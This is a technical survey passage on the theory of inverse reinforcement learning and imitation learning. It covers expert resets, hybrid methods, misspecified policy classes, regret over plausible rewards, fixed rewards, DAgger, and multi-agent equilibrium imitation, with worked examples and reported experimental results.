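*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) describes a task shaped like a tree. At each of $H$ steps the learner takes one of $A$ branches, and the expert always takes the leftmost. Every reward function in the class is 1 at a single leaf and 0 elsewhere. A learner that doesn't know where the branches lead has to try on the order of $A^H$ paths to find the rewarded leaf. With two branches and 20 steps, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves.

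Swamy and colleagues prove that standard methods need this many interactions whether the policy player best-responds or takes no-regret steps. This is consistent with the earlier bounds for OAL and MB-TAIL, which are polynomial in the number of states, because the tree has about $A^H$ states. It isn't a lower bound for imitation in general, since behavioural cloning can learn the whole leftmost path from a single demonstration. Standard methods need so many interactions because their reinforcement learning step ignores the demonstrations. A learner that remembers the tree has to explore it only once, because the branches stay the same when the reward changes.

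Even if the reward is set low everywhere except on the expert's path, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm still has to try the other paths to discover that their reward is low, as *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The paper proposes making the Q-function pessimistic, so that the learner has no reason to try them.

### Starting from the expert's states

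Swamy and colleagues place the learner in states from the demonstrations. One of their algorithms, MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming), starts with the last step of the task. It puts the learner in a state that the expert reached at that step, tries a random action, and uses many such trials to choose a policy for the step. It then moves back one step, tries random actions there, and follows the policy it has already chosen for the rest of the episode. In the tree with two branches and 20 steps, the learner must try two actions in each of 20 states, so it needs 40 trials instead of about a million.

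In a second version of the algorithm, a no-regret method picks one reward per round, and the learner trains on that reward from the expert's states. Swamy and colleagues say that an earlier draft of their paper wrongly concluded that this could not work. Training from the expert's states only guarantees a policy that competes with others visiting similar states, and the best policy for an inferred reward may visit very different ones. The learner may therefore miss the best response, but it doesn't need one, because policy error only compares it with the expert. It only needs what Swamy and colleagues call an "expert-competitive response", a policy that does about as well as the expert under the current reward.

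Starting training episodes from the expert's states gives a weaker guarantee over long episodes. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average training error, on a scale where losing the reward of a whole episode counts as 1, the imitation gap can be as large as $\bar\varepsilon H^2$. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and one wrong action at the start sends the learner over a cliff, after which it loses 1 per step. A policy that makes this mistake with probability 0.01 loses about 1 per episode on average. Training starts equally often from each of the 100 steps, and only episodes that start at the first step can reveal the mistake. The average training error is therefore 0.0001, and multiplying by $100^2$ gives the loss of 1. Training only from the true start would give an error of 0.01 for the same policy, a hundred times larger.

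Their practical method, FILTER, starts some episodes from the expert's states and the rest from the usual starting state. They tested it on three simulated walking robots with 25 demonstrations each, and on two large mazes with the full demonstration data from a standard benchmark, using 10 runs per task. FILTER learned faster than a strengthened version of GAIL on four of the five tasks. It worked best with half the episodes starting from the expert's states for the robots, and with all of them starting there in the mazes, where exploration is harder. The method needs an environment that can put the learner in any state, which many simulators allow but a physical robot usually doesn't.

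### Training on the expert's data

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the expert as the comparator but remove the need for resets. They define an "expert-relative regret oracle" as a method whose policies satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^E_{r_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{r_k}\big)\le\mathrm{Reg}_\pi(K)$$

for every sequence of rewards. The left side is $K$ times policy error, so what they call regret is an upper bound on the quantity that the decomposition needs. A method can meet this requirement without finding the best policy for any reward, and it may do badly in some rounds if it makes up for them in others.

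A tree with four leaves shows how much easier this can be. The expert always goes to the first leaf. Each inferred reward is 0.5 there and 1 at one of the other three leaves, and the rewards cycle through those three.

| Learner | Policy error | Average per-round optimality gap | Imitation gap if one of the three is the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best-responds to each reward | −0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |

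The best-responding learner has to find a new leaf in every round, and it imitates the expert less well because the alternating rewards leave a large reward error. However, the per-round optimality gap penalises the learner that copies the expert perfectly.

Their algorithm HyPE (hybrid policy emulation) fits its Q-function to a mixture of demonstrations and the learner's own trajectories, so the learner gets data from good states without being reset to them. After $M$ training steps on one reward, the shortfall from the expert is bounded by a term of order $H^2/\sqrt M$. HyPE repeats this training for every reward, and the reward player needs about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so the bound implies a total of order $H^6/\varepsilon^4$ training steps. OPT-AIL's bound grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$. HyPE's bound also requires Bellman completeness and an environment of low complexity, so it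 does not prove that mixing in expert data gives the exponential saving that resets give in the tree.

A second algorithm, HyPER, learns a model of the environment from both kinds of data and resets the learner to expert states inside the model. Its bound on policy error is $H^2(\bar\varepsilon_\pi+2\sqrt{\bar\varepsilon_M})$, where $\bar\varepsilon_\pi$ and $\bar\varepsilon_M$ are the average errors of the policy and model updates. Model errors therefore also raise the bound more as episodes get longer.

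Ren and colleagues tested HyPE and HyPER on MuJoCo robots with 64 demonstrations and occasional random actions. The two algorithms earned the most reward, with 1 million interactions for HyPE and 150,000 for HyPER, and their lead was larger on harder tasks. In a large maze, every earlier interactive method they tried earned no reward, including FILTER. FILTER had succeeded in the 2023 maze tests, but there it had also relied on training with the expert's actions. HyPE alone did worse than behavioural cloning in the large maze but beat it when combined with real resets. HyPER matched cloning with about a tenth of the interactions that HyPE with resets needed, then surpassed cloning. Later in 2024, OPT-AIL matched or beat both FILTER and HyPE on its eight control tasks.

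### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Both papers assume that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. This may not hold for a robot whose joints or sensors differ from its human demonstrator's. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* cites a lower bound showing that some structure is then necessary. If a policy class has up to $2^H$ members and doesn't contain the expert's policy, an algorithm may need a number of queries proportional to the size of the class, even if it can query the expert's Q-value at any state and action.

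The paper's condition uses the advantage $A^\pi_r(s,a)=Q^\pi_r(s,a)-V^\pi_r(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. Its reward-agnostic policy completeness error is

$$\epsilon_\Pi=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\mathbb E_{s\sim d^E}\big[\max_a A^\pi_r(s,a)\big]-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb E_{s\sim d^E}\Big[\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A^\pi_r(s,a)\Big]\Big\}.$$

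The first term is the largest improvement over $\pi$ that any choice of actions could achieve in the expert's states. The second is the largest improvement that a policy in the class $\Pi$ could achieve. The outer maximum is over every policy and reward that might come up, because both change from round to round and aren't known in advance.

Taking the worst case over rewards is more than a convenience for the proof, because the reward can determine whether the learner can match the expert. In one example, an episode has one step and starts in state $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. The expert goes left in $x$ and right in $y$, but the learner can't distinguish the two states. If the reward is 1 for going left in $x$ and 0 otherwise, the learner can match the expert's expected reward by always going left. Under a second reward, which is 1 for taking the expert's action in either state and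 0 otherwise, the expert gets 1 and every policy available to the learner gets 0.5 on average.

The gap under the second reward is always 0.5, so the reward player can keep choosing that reward. The learner is then indifferent between left and right and may settle on always going right. If the first reward is the true one, the learner's imitation gap is 0.5, although the class contains a policy with a gap of zero. A part of the expert's behaviour that the learner can't reproduce has kept it from learning a part that it can. The completeness error here is 0.5, all of it from the second reward.

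The paper's algorithm, GUITAR, runs the same backwards search as MMDP and picks rewards by mirror descent. With unlimited demonstrations, its imitation gap after $K$ rounds is at most

$$H\epsilon_\Pi+H^2\varepsilon+H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{K}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy of the policy search. The proof uses the performance difference lemma with the expert's states, then replaces the expert's action in each state with the best action. Splitting the resulting advantage into the part that the class can achieve and the part that it can't gives the first two terms.

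Replacing the expert's action with the best action under each reward makes the bound loose for experts who don't always choose the best action. Suppose the expert plays $a$ with probability 3/4 and $b$ otherwise, and $\Pi$ contains only this policy. The learner then matches the expert exactly, but if the reward class contains a reward of 1 for $b$ and 0 for $a$, the completeness error is 0.75. Keeping the expert's actions in the first term would avoid this, since the error could then never be positive when $\Pi$ contains the expert, and the rest of the proof would still work.

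The paper also suggests starting such a learner from the states visited by the best policy in its own class, the one with the smallest worst-case gap to the expert. Starting from these states, GUITAR was the only interactive method to solve a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. The experiment assumed that data from this best policy were already available, which is rarely true in practice. The theory is less clear about which states the extra data must cover, because the main text requires those of the learner's best policy, while the lemmas in the appendix require those of the expert, some of which lie beyond the barrier.

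### Minimising regret over plausible rewards

Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, use the best policy for each reward as the comparator. Their concern is that an algorithm may infer a reward that explains the demonstrations well but misses the purpose of the task. They therefore keep a set of plausible rewards and look for the policy

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\min_{\pi}\max_{r\in\mathcal R_\Delta}\big(V^*_r-V^\pi_r\big),\qquad \mathcal R_\Delta=\{r\in\mathcal R:V^*_r-V^E_r\le\Delta\}.$$

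The set contains every reward under which the expert's value is within $\Delta$ of the optimum. Their papers use $-\delta$ for $\Delta$ and often add an entropy bonus. For each of these rewards, regret exceeds the gap to the expert by $V^*_r-V^E_r$, so the worst-case regret exceeds the worst-case gap by at most $\Delta$.

The set is what connects this objective to the demonstrations. Take the expert who plays $a$ with probability 3/4, and rewards that assign $x$ to $a$ and $1-x$ to $b$:

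| $\Delta$ | Plausible values of $x$ | Probability of $a$ that minimises worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only | any |
| 0.1 | 0.43 to 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |

When $\Delta=0$, the only remaining reward is the same for both actions, so the learner gets no information from it. For positive values up to 0.25, the learner copies the expert even though the objective never compares the two directly. At 0.75, every reward is plausible, so the demonstrations have no effect and the learner picks each action half the time. Zhou and Li treat the size of the set as a parameter to tune based on the learned policy's performance.

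In their own example, a task succeeds only if the agent reaches each of two states with probability at least one half. The expert's choice at the start determines how often it reaches each. The reward function that best explains the demonstrations rewards only one of the states, and its optimal policy reaches the other less than a quarter of the time. Minimising worst-case regret over a sufficiently large set of rewards produces a policy that succeeds.

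*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) gives conditions under which the method finds an acceptable policy. The expert has a regret of at most $\Delta$ under every reward in the set, so the policy with the smallest worst-case regret does too. The learned policy is therefore acceptable if the set contains a reward that ranks all acceptable policies above all unacceptable ones, and every policy within $\Delta$ of the optimum under that reward is acceptable. The same argument applies to a learner that matches the expert, so although it supports using a set of rewards instead of a single one, it doesn't show that regret is a better objective than the gap to the expert.

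To estimate regret, the algorithm trains a second policy, the antagonist, to be optimal under the current reward. The reward player then looks for plausible rewards under which the antagonist beats the learner by the most. The antagonist has to solve the full exploration problem that Swamy and colleagues wanted to avoid, and if it fails, the algorithm underestimates the learner's regret.

Even so, Zhou and Li found that PAGAR learned faster than GAIL and a variant of it in small mazes where the agent sees only the area in front of it. It also did better when the demonstrations came from a different maze. In offline tests on four simulated robots, adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the average score from 81 to 93 on HalfCheetah and from 113 to 121 on Ant. The gain was smaller on Hopper, and there was none on Walker2d. These tests used only four seeds, and the HalfCheetah scores without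 PAGAR varied widely.

### Trying to exceed the expert

Imitation learning with double exploration (ILDE) aims to beat the expert by rewarding novelty. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, train a model to predict the next state from the demonstrations. The learner earns a curiosity reward $I(\pi)$ for going where this model predicts badly, and tries to minimise

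$$\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[V^E_r-V^\pi_r-\lambda I(\pi)\big].$$

The second kind of exploration is an optimism bonus for states and actions that the learner's own data don't yet cover.

Their theorem compares the learner with the policy $\pi^\star$ that minimises this objective. They define regret as the learner's total excess loss over $\pi^\star$ under the worst single reward, and the expert's value cancels in the subtraction. With $T$ episodes, the regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, plus a term for errors in the demonstrations. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ episodes.

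The theorem shows that the learner approaches $\pi^\star$, but not that $\pi^\star$ beats the expert. Since $\pi^\star$ does at least as well on the objective as the expert's policy,

$$V^E_r-V^{\pi^\star}_r\le\lambda\big(I(\pi^\star)-I(\pi^E)\big)\qquad\text{for every }r\in\mathcal R.$$

ILDE assumes that the class contains $-r$ whenever it contains a reward $r$. Applying the inequality to $-r$ gives the same limit on how far $\pi^\star$ can exceed the expert. A larger $\lambda$ therefore allows both a larger gain and a larger loss, and which occurs depends on whether the true reward favours novelty.

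Atari games often do favour novelty, because a player who survives longer sees more of the game. Zhao, Yu and colleagues gave each learner a tenth of the recording of a single life in six games. The table shows the average score relative to the expert's, over 10 seeds:

| Method | Average score, expert = 1 | Games in which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation only | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
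| Curiosity only | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| ILDE without the imitation reward | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| ILDE | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

Curiosity accounts for most of the improvement over the expert. Adding the imitation reward helped on average, but the results varied greatly between seeds. In StarGunner, ILDE averaged 25,361 with a standard deviation of 38,557, while the expert averaged 22,495. The gains over curiosity alone were smaller on four simulated robots, and on Walker2d the two averaged 998 and 997. Zhao, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE depends on a match between the task and novelty, and that their theorem doesn't cover the practical version.

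### Poor experts and wrong rewards

The choice of comparator matters most when the expert is far from optimal under some rewards but not others. Suppose there are three actions and the expert always plays $b$. The designer considers two rewards plausible. The first pays 0.6 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and 0.4 for $c$. The second pays 0.5 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and 1 for $c$. A third reward, which the designer has overlooked, pays 1 for $b$ and nothing for the others. The table shows how much more than the expert each learner earns:

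| Learner | Actions | First reward | Second reward | Overlooked reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert | always $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximises its guaranteed lead over the expert | $a$ 6/7, $c$ 1/7 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −1 |
| Minimises worst-case regret | $a$ 2/7, $c$ 5/7 | −0.04 | 0.36 | −1 |
| Optimal for the first reward | always $a$ | 0.10 | 0 | −1 |
| Optimal for the second reward | always $c$ | −0.10 | 0.50 | −1 |

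If one of the two plausible rewards is the true one, a learner can beat this expert without risk. MWAL had already shown that this is possible when the learner is compared with the expert. Minimising regret gives up a little under the first reward for a large gain under the second, where the expert gets only half the possible reward. Minimising regret suits a designer who trusts the rewards and suspects that the expert is poor. Comparing with the expert is better if the learner must never do worse than the demonstrations.

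When the true reward is the overlooked one, only copying the expert is safe. If this reward is added to the set, the learner with the guaranteed lead goes back to copying the expert, but the learner that minimises worst-case regret plays $b$ two thirds of the time and $c$ otherwise, so it still loses 0.33 under that reward. More demonstrations wouldn't help the designer decide between the two, because an expert who always plays $b$ behaves the same under all three rewards.

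## Imitation without a changing reward: fixed rewards, DAgger and games

In nearly all the algorithms so far, the inferred reward changes in response to the learner. Imitation can also work with a fixed reward, or with no inferred reward at all. Comparing these methods with the earlier ones helps separate the difficulties of a changing reward from those of imitation itself.

### A single fixed reward

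The simplest reward one can build from demonstrations is

$$r^{D}(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }(s,a)\text{ appears in the demonstrations,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) proves that one run of ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward is enough to imitate a deterministic expert. Li and colleagues used the same kind of reward in their grid experiment.

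In Ciosek's setting, the task goes on forever without episodes, and a policy's value is its average reward per step, which lies between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the expert is deterministic and that the expert and the learner can each get from any state to any other without being tied to a fixed cycle. The expert's mixing time $\tau$ is the number of steps it needs, from any starting state, to come close to its long-run distribution over states.

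Suppose the demonstrations contain

$$N\ge\max\{800\,S,\;450\ln(2/\delta)\}\,\frac{\tau^3}{\eta^2}$$

steps. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the optimal policy for $r^D$ has an occupancy within total variation distance $\eta$ of the expert's. This means that the two policies' probabilities for any set of state-action pairs differ by at most $\eta$. The imitation gap is also at most $\eta$, under every reward between 0 and 1.

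The proof starts with the expert's reward under $r^D$, which is 1 in every state that the demonstrations contain. If the expert spends a fraction $\kappa_D$ of its time in other states, it earns $1-\kappa_D$, so the optimal policy earns at least that much.

A learner that earns $1-\kappa$ agrees with the expert in at least that fraction of its steps. Each disagreement may take it to an unusual state, and getting back to the expert's normal behaviour costs at most $4\tau$ in true reward. Ciosek therefore obtains

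$$V^{\pi}_{r^{\rm true}}\ge(1-\kappa)\,V^{E}_{r^{\rm true}}-4\tau\kappa.$$

Because $r^D$ never changes, standard regret guarantees apply to it directly. Ciosek assumes that the solver finds the optimal policy, but the inequality is linear in $\kappa$, so it also holds on average for a random draw from $K$ policies. If $\mathrm{Reg}(K)$ is their regret under $r^D$, then

$$V^{E}_{r^{\rm true}}-V^{\hat\pi}_{r^{\rm true}}\le(1+4\tau)\Big(\kappa_D+\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(K)}{K}\Big).$$

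Regret here is measured against the best policy for $r^D$, and both the reward and that policy stay fixed across rounds. The algorithm needs no relabelling, no reward player and no function class that suits a whole set of rewards. But low regret under $r^D$ doesn't guarantee good imitation, because going from $r^D$ to the true reward multiplies the error by $1+4\tau$. With $\tau=5$, a shortfall of 0.01 allows an imitation gap of 0.21.

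The required amount of data is also very large: a billion steps for 100 states, $\tau=5$ and $\eta=0.1$. This is partly because the proof bounds $\kappa_D$ by the error in all the observed state frequencies, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. But only the states missing from the data matter, and for independent samples their total probability shrinks as $S/N$, which is why MB-TAIL needs few demonstrations.

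### Why the expert must be deterministic

In the earlier example, the expert plays $a$ with probability 3/4 and $b$ otherwise. The demonstrations soon contain both actions, so $r^D$ is 1 for both and every policy is optimal under $r^D$. A learner that always plays $b$ therefore has no regret, but its imitation gap under the true reward $(1,0)$ is 0.75.

No other fixed reward solves this problem, because every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, and the solver may return it. In the earlier example, where the reward changed, a random draw from the deterministic policies matched this expert. An entropy bonus also solves the problem, because it makes the optimal policy itself random.

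In continuous tasks, the learner almost never repeats a demonstrated state and action exactly. Ciosek's experiments therefore use a reward of 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated pair, though the theorem doesn't cover this reward. On four simulated robots, with five seeds each, training on this reward was competitive with GAIL and other methods for most amounts of data. With 16 demonstrations, every method except behavioural cloning worked well. A run on Hopper took 99 minutes, compared with 214 for GAIL, which also has to train a discriminator.

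Fixed labels don't always produce a fixed reward. SQIL, one of the methods in the comparison, labels expert data with 1 and the learner's own data with 0. The average label of a state-action pair therefore depends on how often the learner visits it, so it changes during training. *SR-Reward* (2025) trains its reward at the same time as the policy but from demonstrations alone, so the reward does not depend on the learner's behaviour. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) also avoids an adversary, partly because adversarial rewards change as the policy changes.

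### DAgger: the states change instead

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, uses no reward at all, but it needs an expert who can answer questions during training. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe each round as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round, the expert acts instead.
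2. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of these states.
3. Add the answers to the dataset and train the next policy on everything collected so far.

Let $\ell(s,\pi)$ be the probability that $\pi$ disagrees with the expert in state $s$, or an upper bound on it. The loss in round $k$ is

$$\ell_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big],$$

where $d^{\pi_k}$ averages the learner's state distribution over the $H$ steps. The expert's answer in a given state stays the same from round to round. The loss changes because each new policy visits different states. Old data therefore need no relabelling, unlike the stored rewards in OPT-AIL.

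Training on all the data so far is follow-the-leader, which can fail against arbitrary losses. Ross and colleagues assume strongly convex losses, whose curvature makes follow-the-leader a no-regret algorithm. Their analysis also works with any other no-regret algorithm. The learner can't just best-respond to the current loss, as MWAL does to the current reward, because a different policy would visit different states and change the loss.

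The no-regret guarantee bounds the learner's average loss by $\varepsilon_K+\gamma_K$. Here $\varepsilon_K$ is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, and $\gamma_K$ is the average regret against it. To turn disagreements into lost reward, the proof uses the performance difference lemma with the learner's states and the expert's Q-function. If one wrong action costs at most $u$ when the expert takes over afterwards, then

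$$V^{E}_{r^{\rm true}}-V^{\hat\pi}_{r^{\rm true}}\le uH(\varepsilon_K+\gamma_K),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is a random draw from the $K$ policies. The first round adds a term of order $uH/K$, because its states come from the expert.

The proof compares the learner's loss with that of the best policy in the class, and its reward with the expert's. If the class contains the expert, $\varepsilon_K$ is zero. The true reward enters only through $u$, so there is no reward error to control. When the number of trajectories per round is limited, Ross and colleagues bound the sampling error with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, as OPT-AIL's proof does for the learner's trajectories.

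For behavioural cloning with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the expert's states, the corresponding bound is $H^2\varepsilon$. In a task with 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.001, that bound is 1,000, which is the entire reward. If the learner has the same error rate in its own states and $u=5$, it loses at most 5. This advantage disappears if a single mistake can ruin the whole episode, because $u$ is then close to $H$.

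In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer from images. Cloning didn't improve with more laps of expert driving, since the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's policy no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck in front of an obstacle. The expert always jumped earlier, so the demonstrations contained no such situation. DAgger recorded what the expert would do there and added it to the training data.

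### How much the queries are worth

Later work has narrowed DAgger's theoretical advantage. For a deterministic expert and a finite policy class $\Pi$, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* bounds DAgger's imitation gap after $N$ trajectories at order $uH\log|\Pi|/N$. Cloning with the logarithmic loss achieves $R\log|\Pi|/N$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. If the reward per step is at most 1, then $R=H$, and cloning's gap also grows only linearly with the horizon. The paper proves that no interactive method can do better in general without further assumptions on the policy class.

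This comparison counts trajectories, but DAgger's expert has to label every state in each one. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. In their variant, STAGGER, the expert labels one randomly chosen state per round, and the imitation gap is of order $uH\log|\Pi|/n$ after $n$ labels. If a label costs $C$ times as much as a recorded state-action pair, cloning on the same budget has a bound of $RH\log|\Pi|/(Cn)$. For $R=100$, $u=2$ and $C=5$, STAGGER's bound is ten times smaller. On four simulated robots, STAGGER generally matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels.

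The same scheme is now common in training language models. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and a teacher model supplies its next-token probabilities for them. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) places this method alongside DAgger's reduction to no-regret learning. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) identifies a separate benefit of interaction when the student's policy class doesn't contain the teacher.

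### Games: matching the expert is not enough

In the settings covered so far, a learner that matches the expert's occupancy has an imitation gap of zero under every reward. Matching occupancy is not enough when several agents act together and any of them may stop cooperating. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, give the example of a navigation app that recommends routes to many drivers. The app learns from demonstrations of good recommendations, but each driver is free to ignore the route it recommends.

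Write $V^{\sigma}_i$ for agent $i$'s value if everyone follows the recommendations $\sigma$, and $V^{\sigma,\phi}_i$ for its value if it alone departs from them according to a rule $\phi$. The value gap is the largest difference $V^{E}_i-V^{\sigma}_i$ over all agents. Tang and colleagues use "regret" for the most that any agent can gain by deviating. It is a different quantity from the regret defined earlier, so we call it deviation regret:

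$$D(\sigma)=\max_{i,\phi}\big(V^{\sigma,\phi}_i-V^{\sigma}_i\big).$$

The regret gap is $D(\sigma)-D(E)$, where $E$ stands for the expert's recommendations. With only one agent, the best deviation is to switch to the optimal policy, so $D(\sigma)=V^*-V^\sigma$. The optimal value cancels in the subtraction and the regret gap equals the imitation gap. With several agents, one agent's gain from deviating splits into

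$$V^{\sigma,\phi}_i-V^{\sigma}_i=\underbrace{V^{\sigma,\phi}_i-V^{E,\phi}_i}_{\text{difference after the deviation}}+\underbrace{V^{E,\phi}_i-V^{E}_i}_{\text{gain under the expert}}+\underbrace{V^{E}_i-V^{\sigma}_i}_{\text{value gap}}.$$

Ordinary imitation controls only the value gap. The difference after a deviation depends on what the learner recommends in states that agents reach only when one of them ignores its recommendation.

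Tang and colleagues show how large this difference can be in a game with two agents who share the same reward. At the start, the joint action $(a_1,a_1)$ leads to a path with no reward. If agent 1 plays $a_2$ instead, the agents reach a state $x$, where $(a_2,a_1)$ leads to a path with a reward of 1 per step.

The expert recommends $(a_1,a_1)$ at the start and $(a_3,a_3)$ in $x$. Agent 1 can reach $x$ on its own, but it can't produce $(a_2,a_1)$ there because agent 2 plays $a_3$. Neither agent gains by deviating, so the expert's deviation regret is zero. The learner's recommendations differ only in $x$, where it recommends $(a_1,a_1)$. Agent 1 can now play $a_2$ twice and collect $H-2$.

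As long as both agents obey, they never reach $x$, so the learner's occupancy matches the expert's. Policy error and reward error would both be zero for any sequence of inferred rewards, yet the regret gap is $H-2$. More demonstrations don't help, because none contains $x$.

The deviation in this game would benefit both agents, so a large regret gap is not always harmful. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and a large gap is harmful. Player 2 can move to a state where the two play a version of matching pennies that favours player 1. At equilibrium player 2 avoids that state, so the demonstrations don't show player 1's strategy there. If the learner plays badly in that state, player 2 can go there and exploit the learner. No algorithm that relies only on demonstrations avoids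 a loss proportional to the horizon in this game.

In the other direction, the regret gap controls the value gap if the classes of rewards and deviations are complete. If the reward is −1 for one joint action in one state and 0 otherwise, any agent can avoid the penalty by choosing a different action, so deviation regret is the expected number of times that joint action occurs in that state. A learner whose deviation regret never exceeds the expert's therefore can't use any joint action in any state more often than the expert does. Since both act equally often in total, their occupancies must match.

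### Controlling the regret gap

The learner must find out what the expert would do after a deviation. Tang and colleagues consider two conditions that make this possible. The expert either visits every state with probability at least $\beta$ or answers the learner's questions, as in DAgger. They again assume that a single mistake reduces the total reward by at most $u$.

| Method | Condition | Regret gap, up to constants | Where the method measures its error $\varepsilon$ |
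|---|---|---|---|
| Joint cloning | every state has probability at least $\beta$ | $\varepsilon uH/\beta$ | expert's states |
| Joint adversarial imitation | every state has probability at least $\beta$ | $\varepsilon uH/\beta$ | difference between occupancies |
| MALICE | every state has probability at least $\beta$ | $\varepsilon uH$ | demonstrations, reweighted for the worst deviation |
| BLADES | expert answers queries | $\varepsilon uH$ | learner's states under the worst deviation |

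Joint adversarial imitation lets the learner interact with the environment, but its worst-case bound is no better than cloning's. MALICE's bound doesn't contain $\beta$, but because of the reweighting, its $\varepsilon$ can be up to $1/\beta$ times the cloning error.

BLADES extends DAgger. In each round, it runs the learner's recommendations under every possible deviation and asks the expert what it would recommend in the resulting states. The loss is the largest disagreement over all agents and deviations:

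$$\ell_k(\sigma)=\max_{i,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\sigma_k,\phi}}\big[\ell(s,\sigma)\big].$$

A maximum of convex functions is convex, so no-regret methods still work. The distribution of states is again what varies between rounds. The comparator is the expert under the same deviation. The proof applies DAgger's step from disagreements to lost reward twice, once with the deviation and once without it.

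Running every deviation is impractical. An agent with 3 actions in 10 states has $3^{30}$ deviation rules, about 200 trillion. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in two-player zero-sum games with the MURMAIL algorithm. In each round, one player explores under a reward that measures how much the other player's learned policy differs from the expert's. This reward changes as the learner improves, but the algorithm uses it to choose queries, not to estimate the true reward. The algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^8$ queries.

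MAIL-WARM, the algorithm in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, reduces the number of queries to order $1/\varepsilon^2$, the best possible dependence on $\varepsilon$. One player first does reward-free exploration while the other follows the expert. At an accuracy of 0.1, the smaller exponent alone reduces the number of queries by a factor of a million.

In some games, imitation needs neither queries nor full coverage. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) considers experts whose policies are optimal whatever the other agents do. An agent's best deviation from the learned behaviour is then to return to its expert policy, which keeps play close to the demonstrated states. With $n$ agents, a cloning error of $\varepsilon$ and a discount factor of $\gamma$, no agent can gain more than order $n\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ by deviating.
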